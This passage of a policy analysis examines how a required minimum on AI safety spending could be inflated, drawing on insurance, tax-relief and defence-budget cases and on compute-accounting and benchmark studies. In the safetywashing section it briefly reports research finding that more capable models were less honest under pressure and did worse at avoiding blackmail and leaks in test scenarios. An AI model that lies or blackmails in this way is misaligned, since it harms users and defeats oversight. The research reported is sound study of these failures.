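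In another rule that year, CMS (2022) brought back fuller reporting for Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, which have their own 85 percent minimum. These plans had been reporting only their percentage and any money they owed, and a regulator can't redo the calculation from those two numbers.

### Meeting the ratio with higher claims

A strict definition of quality improvement does not stop an insurer from spending more on claims. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $75 in claims, leaving $25 for administration and profit. To raise the share of premiums spent on claims to 80 percent, it can cut premiums to $93.75, which leaves $18.75, or let claims rise to $80, which leaves $20. The insurer keeps more by letting claims rise, although Congress wanted lower premiums.

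The minimum also gives insurers less reason to control costs. An insurer below 80 percent has to pay the staff who negotiate prices and question bills, but any money the staff save goes to customers as rebates.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested this argument with insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers whose ratios had averaged less than the new minimum over the five years before the law with insurers that already met it. Once the rule took effect, the ratios of the insurers below the minimum rose by about the size of their shortfall. Nearly all of the increase came from higher claims, which grew by 7 percent for individual policies. The estimate for employers' policies was 2 percent, but it was imprecise. Premiums hardly changed. The published version, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), also reports that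 claims rose nearly one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum.

Insurers did pay out more money, and relabelling cannot explain the increase. Their administrative spending may have fallen slightly, but by far too little to account for the growth in claims. The extra spending was padding if hospitals simply charged more for the same treatments, but patients gained something if insurers covered more care or paid a larger part of each bill. Marone told the American Economic Association that lower out-of-pocket costs probably explained some of the increase. She and her co-authors did not try to determine whether the rule left people better or worse off overall.

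Other parts of the reform began at about the same time, including free preventive care and cover for children up to the age of 26. These applied to insurers in both groups, so the comparison removes any effect that was the same for both. They could still bias the result if the low-ratio insurers had been selling less generous plans, since those insurers would have had more to add. But the spending minimum is the more likely cause, because it would be a strange coincidence if the new benefits had raised each insurer's claims by roughly the amount it needed to reach 80 percent.

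Insurers' ratios improved under the rule, but that doesn't show that customers saved money. The share of people with individual policies whose insurer was below 80 percent fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2013. According to Cicala and colleagues, CMS has estimated customers' savings by applying the old ratios to current claims. For the insurer that raised its claims from $75 to $80, the old ratio of 75 percent would imply a premium of $106.67. CMS would therefore credit the rule with saving customers $6.67, even though the premium was $100 both before and after the rule.

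### Research tax relief in the UK

The UK gives companies tax relief based on how much they spend on qualifying research. Unlike in China, there is no threshold, so every extra pound a company classifies as research increases its relief. HMRC, the UK tax authority, lists claims for spending that was not part of qualifying research among common errors.

For several years HMRC underestimated error and fraud in R&D tax relief. It first estimated that they had taken 3.6 percent of the relief in 2020-21, or £336 million. After investigating a random sample of claims, it raised its estimate for the same year to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, according to BDO's *HMRC estimates error and fraud accounts for over £1bn of R&D claims* and the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). The rate was 24.4 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies.

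Much of the misreporting may have been careless, and companies have little reason to look for mistakes that benefit them. The economics blog haskelecon (2026) quotes HMRC's finding that about half of the claims contained some non-compliance, while fewer than 10 percent, making up less than 5 percent of the value, showed signs of fraud. The US charities that under-reported their fundraising costs showed a similar pattern.

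The government responded with several measures at once, including more HMRC staff, compulsory disclosure and revised rates of relief, according to Tax Cloud's *R&D Tax Statistics* (2025). Companies must now submit a form that describes their projects and breaks down the costs. HMRC also now checks 20 percent of claims before paying them, according to BDO's *R&D tax enquiries*.

The rate of error and fraud in UK R&D tax credits fell from 17.6 percent in 2021-22 to 9.9 percent in 2022-23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* puts the 2022-23 rate at 14.7 percent in the small-company scheme and 3.3 percent in the scheme used mainly by large companies. It also gives HMRC's projections of 6.5 percent for 2023-24 and 5.9 percent for 2024-25, which assume that the reforms keep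 working.

This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from the added reporting. The form became compulsory only in August 2023, so many companies had already claimed for 2022-23 without it. The lower rates of relief for small companies also came too late to explain the fall, because they applied only to spending from April 2023. The extra staff and closer checking are therefore likelier causes. Part of the fall may also come from a change in HMRC's method, which now counts only spending that companies incurred within the accounting period.

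Research tax relief cost £8.0 billion in 2025-26, according to Azets' *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, reports that its head qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts for that year, partly because error and fraud in the relief were still material. Since May 2026 HMRC has been running a voluntary pilot in which smaller companies can get guidance on difficult parts of a claim before they submit it, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*.

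### Defence spending and a looser category

Governments that report their own spending have the same incentive. In 2014 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. The UK reported that it met the target in 2015, after it began counting items such as war pensions and some contributions to United Nations peacekeeping. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded the following year that the UK would have missed the target without these changes, although NATO's guidelines defined defence spending broadly enough to allow them.

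At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members set a target of spending 5 percent of GDP on defence and related areas by 2035. At least 3.5 percent has to go to core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to a looser "related" category, which includes protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the defence industry. Most governments already pay for some of this. A country with a GDP of €1 trillion that already spends €15 billion on suitable ports, railways and network security could reach the full 1.5 percent without any new spending. In 2025 Italian ministers suggested that a planned bridge to Sicily, costing about €13.5 billion, might count.

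A separate category for doubtful items can keep arguments about bridges from affecting the 3.5 percent figure. This works only if governments publish the two figures separately, because readers who see only a 5 percent total cannot tell whether a country bought air defences or reclassified its railways.

### Where inflating the share was easy, and what reduced it

Organisations could inflate their figures most easily when they classified their own costs and had many other costs that resembled the ones being reported. Chinese firms could relabel administrative salaries, and American insurers could assign rent to a quality programme. An AI company that uses one pool of chips for everything could similarly count other computing costs as safety spending. Figures that a customer or supplier had also recorded were harder to falsify.

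Relabelling also increased with the size of the reward. When Chen and colleagues simulated a 6 percent R&D threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 percent to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points. Larger rewards attracted firms with poorer research opportunities, which had more reason to relabel.

The British reforms have the clearest measured effect of the controls; the rate of error and fraud fell by nearly half in a year. Without random enquiries, HMRC would have missed this fall, because its starting estimate would have been 3.6 percent and the later 9.9 percent would have looked like an increase. CMS's ban on overhead removed a known way of raising the medical loss ratio, but the rule change does not by itself show that insurers' figures became more accurate.

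Some evidence also supports checking a few companies thoroughly. Firms that apply to the InnoCom programme must pass a special audit, and Chen and colleagues compared the programme with an ordinary tax credit open to every firm. They measured the tax revenue lost relative to the real research gained, so a lower number is better. InnoCom scored 2.5. The credit scored 0.15 if no firms relabelled other spending as R&D, but 4.13 if they relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The credit would match InnoCom only if relabelling stayed below about 14 percent of reported R&D. These simulations assume that a tax authority watches each firm less closely when it has more firms to watch. That assumption is reasonable, and it is encouraging for AI because a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to examine.

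None of these checks would have caught what the American insurers did, because an auditor could have traced every claim to a real patient and a real bill. Cicala and colleagues detected the increase only by comparing insurers with one another over nine years. An AI company that pads its safety budget with unnecessary tests would also have real invoices and GPU-hours, so to find the padding, an auditor would have to ask who used the test results.

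## Deciding what counts as safety spending

Before an auditor can ask whether a safety test was worth running, someone has to decide which activities count as safety spending, and researchers disagree about this. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US policy research group, defines AI safety as research into the causes of "unintended behavior" in machine learning systems and tools for making them reliable. Wikipedia's wider definition also covers misuse. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes is clearly safety work under Wikipedia's definition, but it may not be under the Center's, because a model that hands over the recipe is doing what the user intended.

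Broad definitions of AI safety usually include any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to decide what to include in its review of 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The definition suits a literature review, where including an extra paper matters little. But a company required to spend a minimum amount on safety could use it to count almost any work, since most product improvements prevent some harm. For example, a model that makes fewer arithmetic errors will give fewer people the wrong dose of medicine.

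### The candidate activities

Almost any definition of safety spending would include alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. This research still overlaps somewhat with ordinary product work, because a tool that shows why a model lied might also show why it failed at algebra. The meaning of the labels can also change. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight", a term for supervising models on work that people cannot easily check, to describe methods for improving performance in mathematics.

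**Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming.** Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious damage, for example by building a weapon. In red-teaming, people or software play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave. Casper and colleagues list testing for national security risks among the things developers do strictly to reduce risk, but the results can also be commercially useful. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software measures a skill the company may want to sell, and research on predicting new abilities may help to produce them. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, worried that such advances could cancel out the safety benefit. A reasonable rule is to count a test as safety spending if the company uses the result to decide on a release or a safeguard.

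The purpose of training models to refuse harmful requests is fairly clear, although companies also want it for commercial reasons. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to explain money laundering. The cost of refusal training is hard to measure because a developer can teach refusals in the same training run that teaches the model everything else about answering questions.

**Preference training.** People or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. This is the most disputed activity on the list. People prefer answers that are harmless and honest, but also correct, clear and complete, so the same training run makes the model both safer and more useful.

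Many developers run software, often another AI model, that checks conversations for misuse. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research agendas need compute while a model is running, for instance to improve the quality of monitoring. But monitoring also catches spammers and payment fraud. Spending on it also grows with the number of customers, so a company whose traffic doubles will spend about twice as much without having improved anything. The AI Futures Project proposes one minimum for serving external customers and another for safety research. Because monitoring uses the compute that serves customers, a company might count it towards both unless the rules forbid it.

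Some security spending belongs in a safety figure, but probably not all of it. Protecting a model from theft reduces harm to the public, because a thief can remove its safeguards. But the model is also the company's most valuable property, and the company would guard it even if it were harmless.

### One developer under three allocation rules

A fictional developer uses 100 million GPU-hours a year, 55 million for research and 45 million to serve customers. This split is close to the baseline in Gan's model, where customers also get 45 percent. Of the developer's research hours, 2 million go to safety research, 1 million to capability tests and red-teaming, 6 million to preference training (including refusals) and 1 million to security. Monitoring takes another 5 million hours from those used to serve customers.

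If the developer counts only safety research and testing, it spends 3 million hours, or 3 percent of its compute, on safety. If it counts all five activities, it spends 15 million hours, or 15 percent. If a regulator required 10 percent, the developer would fall far short under the first definition and comfortably comply under the second.

Much of the gap comes from work with more than one purpose, which is where an allocation rule is needed. There are at least three candidates:

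- A *sole-purpose* rule counts an activity only if the company does it for safety and nothing else.
- A *main-purpose* rule counts the whole activity if safety is the most important reason for it, and none of it otherwise.
- An *extra-cost* rule counts the difference between what the activity cost and what it would have cost without the safety part.

Suppose the developer would have needed 5 million GPU-hours to train its model only to be useful, or 3 million to train it only to be safe. Training for both at once takes 6 million, because the two share much of the work.

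Under the sole-purpose rule, none of the 6 million hours count. The rule is simple to audit, but it gives the company a reason to split the run in two. Separate runs would use 8 million hours, 2 million of them unnecessary, and the 3 million for safety would qualify. The company's safety share would rise from 3 percent (3 million of 100 million hours) to 5.9 percent (6 million of 102 million), even if the finished model were no safer.

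Under the main-purpose rule, either all 6 million hours count or none do, depending on a judgement about motives. A company that wants to report a higher safety share will say that safety came first, and an auditor would find it hard to prove otherwise. This rule is therefore the most open to relabelling.

The extra-cost rule gives

extra cost = 6 million − 5 million = 1 million GPU-hours.

This rule comes closest to measuring what a funder probably wants to know, which is how much the company used for safety that it could have used for something else. It also avoids arguments about motives. If the company teaches refusals only because its customers demand them, the extra million hours still count.

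This method is weak because the 5 million hours is an estimate for a training run that never took place. The company could triple the hours it counts as safety by claiming that useful-only training would have taken 3 million. An auditor could ask for small comparison runs with and without the safety data, but their results might not hold at full size. The result also depends on which purpose the comparison starts from. Usefulness adds 3 million hours to a safety-only run, and safety adds 1 million to a useful-only run. Together these make 4 million, so the two purposes share the other 2 million of the 6 million hours. A company could claim these shared hours for safety unless the rule excludes them.

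The same rules apply to the other activities. The table assumes that half of the security hours go beyond what the company needs to protect its property, and that 4 million of the monitoring hours go beyond ordinary checks for fraud and spam. The main-purpose column is based on the company's most generous view of its own motives.

| Activity (millions of GPU-hours) | Total used | Sole purpose | Main purpose | Extra cost |
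|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference training | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring during use | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Counted as safety | | 3 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Share of all compute | | 3% | 15% | 8.5% |

None of the three rules suits every use. The sole-purpose figure is the hardest to inflate without actually using compute, and the extra-cost figure is more informative. A company could publish both, along with the estimates behind the extra-cost figure. It should not be free to choose a different rule for each activity, because it would then choose whichever gave the higher number.

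### Seven principles for counting compute

Casper and colleagues drew up their accounting principles for a related problem. Some AI laws apply only to models whose development cost or compute exceeds a threshold, so developers have a reason to report less than they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had published guidelines that would leave out repeated computations and discarded versions of a model. Casper and colleagues considered these exclusions loopholes and proposed seven principles instead:

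1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer uses to make a model, including data preparation and versions it later discards.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got from others for free, such as a public dataset. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the cost of making it.
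3. Leave out activities that the developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society and that do not also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, for example when the developer has used another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one is enough. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and uses a lot, and a developer could switch between them to stay below a single threshold.
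7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The third principle exists because a threshold could otherwise discourage safety work, since a developer close to the limit might skip a round of testing to stay below it. But exempting safety work from the count creates the same incentive to relabel other work as safety that a spending minimum does. Suppose a law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to develop, and a company's model took 1.04 × 10²⁶. If the company records 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of preference training as risk reduction, its count falls to 0.99 × 10²⁶ and the law no longer applies. The same entry would also count toward a spending minimum if the company had to meet one.

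Casper and colleagues address this problem with the report in principle 5. A developer that wants an exemption would have to provide a "rigorous, auditable justification" that the activity reduces risk without increasing capabilities. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because work it cannot justify stays in the regulated count. For a spending minimum, the equivalent default is to leave such work out of the safety figure.

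Their rule is stricter than the sole-purpose rule above because it considers effects as well as intentions. It rules out capability spillover, the extent to which safety work also makes models more capable. In Gan's simulations, this spillover is also one of the most valuable things for a regulator to know. The rule helps auditors because a change in a model is easier to measure than a motive. For instance, the company could run the same general tests on a model before and after refusal training. If the scores rose substantially, the claim that the training only reduced risk would be hard to defend.

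However, this condition could exclude some of the best safety work. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should look for techniques that make safety improve along with capability, because later models would then become safer by default. A developer that found such a technique could not exempt it. That may be acceptable in a compute count, where refusing an exemption leads to closer regulation. In a spending minimum, the condition would steer companies towards safety methods that don't improve the product, even when a method that did improve it worked just as well.

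The principles also leave gaps for measuring total safety spending. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour and day-to-day operations from their definition of development, so their count would omit the fictional developer's 5 million hours of monitoring and its red-teamers' salaries. They accept that grey areas are inevitable and leave the detailed standards to later work.

### Safetywashing

A company might try to justify a safety label by showing that the work raised its model's score on a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues tested how well such scores measure safety. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other properties.

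They first collected the results of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to answer people. They then calculated a capabilities score, the weighted combination of these results that best separated the models from one another. For chat models, this score explained about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

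Finally, they ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they have no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

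| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reading and science questions used in scalable oversight research | 78% to 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards | −43% to −28% |
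| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with capability. A developer could raise its results on these by training a larger model and then announce the improvement as progress on safety. In some cases the correlation depended on the formula used to score the model. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in language models, because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates the error in confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

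These results support the more cautious allocation rules for preference training. If the fictional developer defended its 6 million hours with a better score for preferred answers, that would mostly show that its model had become more useful. It would have a stronger case if the training had made the model better at resisting jailbreaks.

The study compared finished models and did not measure the effect of any particular safety technique, so it does not show that half of safety research is really capability research. More capable models may also have come from developers with more money for safety work, which would raise the correlation between capability and benchmark scores even if the benchmark did measure safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. They did not examine interpretability, which lacked well-established benchmarks,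 so the study does not help classify that part of a safety budget.

A shorter account of the work, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, adds that the correlations may change as models improve, as they already had for TruthfulQA. It also leaves out "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of ability. Many dangerous-capability tests are diagnostic, so a correlation with capability is no reason to exclude them from safety spending. One reader objected that correlation is the wrong measure if all models score nearly the same, since no company could advertise a tiny improvement as a breakthrough.

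The models in the 2024 study are now old, and later work gives a more mixed picture. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They gave each model a reason to make a false statement, then asked it about the same fact neutrally to learn what it believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3 percent) but less honest (−59.9 percent). An improved result on this test would be better evidence of safety work than an improved result on TruthfulQA.

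In analyses they describe as exploratory, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60 percent. But knowledge had almost no relationship with resisting jailbreaks (8 percent), and more knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44 percent). When they added newer models, the last two correlations moved to 34 and −16 percent, although chance could explain the changes. Because the correlations depend so much on which models are included, a regulator should not define safety spending by a fixed list of approved benchmarks.

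They also found that a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 on one benchmark, which asks models to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. An auditor who accepts a benchmark result as justification should therefore check what a useless answer would have scored. The result also has to relate to some actual harm. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks often use refusal rates as a measure of real-world harm, although refusal rates do not measure it directly.

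### When safety is part of every team's work

Developers can object to all of these rules by arguing that safety is part of every team's work. An engineer who removes dangerous material from the training data and a product designer who adds a warning are both reducing harm, even if neither belongs to a safety team. A figure that leaves them out will understate the company's safety work. It might also encourage the company to move such work into a separate department, where it would be easier to count but might have less effect on the finished model.

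This is a fair objection to counting by team, but it doesn't limit what counts as safety work. If every training run is partly safety work, the fictional developer could claim all 55 million hours of its research compute, and nobody outside the company could say which hours to remove. By the same argument, safety teams presumably do some capability work. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, even when it would look like an ordinary capability paper if others had released it. Counts of safety staff can likewise include people who do capability work.

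A definition can deal with much of this by classifying pieces of work regardless of who does them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They wanted stricter rules for papers about dangerous AI abilities, but worried that researchers would avoid the rules by not claiming to have found such abilities. Their proposal therefore covers any paper that reports a test for certain listed dangers, whatever the paper concludes. They call this trigger "textual rather than interpretive" because a reader can apply it without guessing what the researchers had in mind.

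A spending definition could work in a similar way. A job would count as safety work only if the company had written a plan beforehand, identifying a harm from a published list and what it would do differently depending on the result. The engineer's data filtering could pass this test as easily as an experiment by the safety team. Companies would learn to write suitable plans, and a plan alone cannot show that the work was useful. But an auditor can compare a specific plan, even a false one, with what happened, which isn't possible with a general claim that safety is everyone's job.

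The extra-cost rule limits how much embedded work can add to the figure. If the engineer's filter uses 10,000 GPU-hours to process data for a training run that uses 10 million, the company can count only the 10,000 as safety spending.

The fictional developer could report 3 million hours of work done solely for safety and, on a separate line, an estimated 5.5 million extra hours from work with several purposes. It could describe in words anything it is unable to estimate, without adding it to either number. Some good work would still go uncounted, such as a design decision that makes a model safer and uses no compute. A developer that relies heavily on such decisions would look worse than it deserves next to one that runs large safety experiments, so a regulator who sees a low figure should ask questions before assuming neglect.

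## Choosing the unit and the total to measure against

The fictional developer's safety work used 3 million GPU-hours, but the developer could also report it in dollars, FLOPs or staff time. It then has to choose a total to divide by. Either choice can change the reported share several-fold without any change in the work.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out | How a company can inflate it |
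|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries and compute in one figure | Whether the price was fair | Charge the safety team more for the same chips |
| GPU-hours | Chip time | How fast the chips are and whether they were working | Reserve idle chips, or count old chips as equal to new ones |
| FLOPs | Calculations performed | Salaries, and whether anyone needed the results | Repeat tests, or assume too high a speed |
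| Staff time | People's work, including work that needs no compute | Compute, and how skilled the people are | Change job titles |

### Converting GPU-hours into FLOPs and dollars

Two formulas connect the measures of compute:

FLOPs = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Peak speed is how many operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips.

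Typical utilisation for large training runs is 30 to 50 percent, according to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also published by Epoch AI, assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on H800 chips, which have slower memory and connections than the similar H100. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards, it assumes 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, which shows how rough such assumptions are. It puts the price at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

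Suppose two developers each report 3 million GPU-hours of safety work. The first uses H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation:

3,000,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The second uses older A100s at 10 percent utilisation. The European Commission (2025) assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second for this chip in its guidelines for AI developers, which gives:

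3,000,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10¹²) × 0.1 ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

The first developer performed 13 times as many calculations in the same number of GPU-hours. The faster chip accounts for a factor of 3.3 and the higher utilisation for a factor of 4. If both paid prices in Denain and Wu's range, each spent between $4.5 million and $9 million.

The second developer did not necessarily waste its chips. Much safety testing consists of running finished models, which has lower utilisation than training them. Denain and Wu also point out that failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs lower utilisation in research. A regulator that rewarded FLOPs alone would give companies a reason to prefer large training runs to careful testing.

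### Inflating compute-hours

A company can increase its reported safety GPU-hours by assigning the safety team chips that would otherwise have stood idle. Reserving 500 chips for a year adds 4.38 million GPU-hours, even if the team runs jobs for only half that time. Since some idle time is normal, an auditor should compare the safety team's idle time with that of other research teams.

For training runs, the auditor can also estimate the FLOPs without using the reported hours. The European Commission gives a rule of thumb for many language models, which is to multiply six FLOPs by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. In one example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about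 53,000 GPU-hours. If a company booked 200,000 H100-hours for the same run, its chips averaged only about 10 percent of their peak speed, and the auditor should ask the company to explain the difference.

A developer can also make its safety budget look larger by doing safety work on older chips and counting every chip-hour equally. Suppose the fictional developer does all its safety work on A100s and everything else on H100s. By peak speed, its 3 million A100-hours equal about 0.9 million H100-hours, so safety's share of all compute falls from 3 percent to 0.9 percent. Epoch AI uses "H100 equivalents" to add up different chips in this way. The world's AI computing capacity was more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

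No single conversion rate between chips suits every kind of work, however. In a test reported in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, the newer B200 chip produced 7.1 times as much text as an H100 when running one model at a certain response speed, and 10 times as much at a faster one. A company could pick whichever rate makes its safety work look largest, so it should fix the rates in advance and publish the hours for each type of chip.

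Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. The reference guide *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit ones. A company that used the 8-bit speed to convert hours of 16-bit work into FLOPs would double its reported total.

Some hours are also worth less because another team can interrupt them. Suppose a safety experiment saves its progress every four hours, and the product team takes its chips back about every ten hours. Each interruption destroys two hours of progress on average, so about a fifth of the experiment's GPU-hours are wasted. The wasted hours still count in full in both GPU-hours and FLOPs, because the chips did the calculations. A price can reflect the difference, because a buyer would pay less for chips that could be taken back at any moment. The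 company should report interruptible hours separately or value them at a lower price.

Redundant test runs are harder to detect from compute figures. They use real chips at normal speed, so they raise GPU-hours, FLOPs and dollars together.

Dollar figures can also mislead when a company owns its chips or rents them in bulk, because it must then set a transfer price, the amount it charges each of its own teams for using them. Suppose the fictional developer charges its safety team $3.00 an hour and everyone else $1.50. Safety's 3 million hours then cost $9 million and the other 97 million hours cost $145.5 million, so safety accounts for 5.8 percent of the dollars but only 3 percent of the hours. The two charges could still add up exactly to the company's real computing bill, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. The company can prevent this by charging every team the same price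 for the same type of chip on the same terms.

### Staff time and job titles

A measure of staff time includes safety work that needs little compute, such as reading a model's conversations for signs of deception. But a headcount is easy to inflate. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, the company can double its reported share to 10 percent by adding "safety" to the titles of another 50.

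*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better ways to record researchers' time and research spending, to find out how far AI systems are taking over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Four of its 14 metrics are also useful for measuring safety spending.

The first tracks how researchers spend their time. Software, perhaps using an AI model that views the researcher's screen, would sort the working day into activities such as debugging code, running experiments and reviewing AI-generated work. Companies would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each. Changing a researcher's job title would not change these records if the work stayed the same. However, the proposed activities do not separate safety research from other research. Debugging looks much the same in both, so the software would also have to record which project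 each task belonged to. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking raises privacy concerns and misses some work, such as thinking about a problem away from the computer.

The second metric is the number and seniority of researchers on each team. It leaves out legal, marketing and other business staff, and people who build products on top of existing models. It would reveal a safety team made up mostly of junior staff, but it relies on the company's own team names.

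The third divides compute, in FLOPs, among training, evaluation, experiments, the company's own use of AI models, and serving customers. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly practical because companies probably track their compute closely already, and software could label each job run on the chips. Here too, "experiments" would include both safety and capability research, so the labels would need to distinguish the two. Companies might also define the categories differently.

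The fourth is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Suppose the fictional developer pays $2 per GPU-hour, so its 55 million research hours cost $110 million, and it spends another $90 million on research staff and other costs. Its capital share is 55 percent. Its safety team spends $6 million on compute and $5 million on staff, for a capital share of about 55 percent as well. If the company then pads the safety budget with another 3 million GPU-hours of repeated tests, the safety team's capital share rises to 71 percent. Chan and colleagues list wasteful computing as a limitation of this metric because it can look like automation. An auditor can use the same effect to look for padding, by comparing the safety team's capital share with that of other research teams. A high share is a reason to look at the individual jobs,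 though it does not prove waste, since some safety research needs a lot of compute.

All four metrics rely mainly on data that companies would collect about themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might struggle to verify these figures, and suggest that independent groups corroborate them or collect some of the data.

### Matching the total to the work

The fictional developer uses 3 million hours of compute solely for safety work. That is 3 percent of all its compute, but 5.5 percent of the 55 million hours it uses for research. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "5.5 percent of compute" might think the company does almost twice as much safety work as it does.

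The company could also make a real error by counting all five safety activities, which take 15 million hours, and dividing by research compute alone:

15 million ÷ 55 million = 27 percent

Five million of those hours are for monitoring customers' use, which is part of the 45 million serving hours, not the total here. A share is only meaningful if everything in the numerator is also in the denominator. The company could correctly report 15 percent of all compute, or separately report 18 percent of research compute (10 of 55 million hours) and 11 percent of serving compute (5 of 45 million).

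Mixing salaries and compute creates the same problem in dollars. The developer's safety team costs $11 million, including salaries. That is 10 percent of the $110 million it spends on research compute, but only 5.5 percent of its full $200 million research budget. The second figure is correct, because the first counts salaries in the safety spending but not in the total.

For safety research, research compute is usually a better total than all compute. If the developer's customers doubled their use, serving them would take 90 million hours, and safety's share of all compute would fall from 3 percent to 2.1 percent even though the company had cut nothing. Research compute is easier to game in one respect, because a company can reclassify some research as serving customers. Publishing the company-wide total alongside the research total makes this easier to notice.

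### Why training compute is the wrong total

A company could choose a much smaller total by counting only the compute it used to train the models it released. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Their estimates for the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that most spending on research compute goes to other work. If final runs took 10 percent of the fictional developer's research compute, they would use 5.5 million hours. The developer could then describe its 3 million safety hours as equal to 55 percent of its training compute.

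This comparison would be another mismatch, because rules for measuring training compute tend to leave out safety tests and much of the other research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which the industry group published in May 2024, makes these recommendations:

- Count every operation equally, whatever the precision of its numbers.
- Calculate the total from the model's design, or estimate it by multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed.
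- Leave out calculations that the developer repeats only to save memory.
- Leave out discarded versions of the model.
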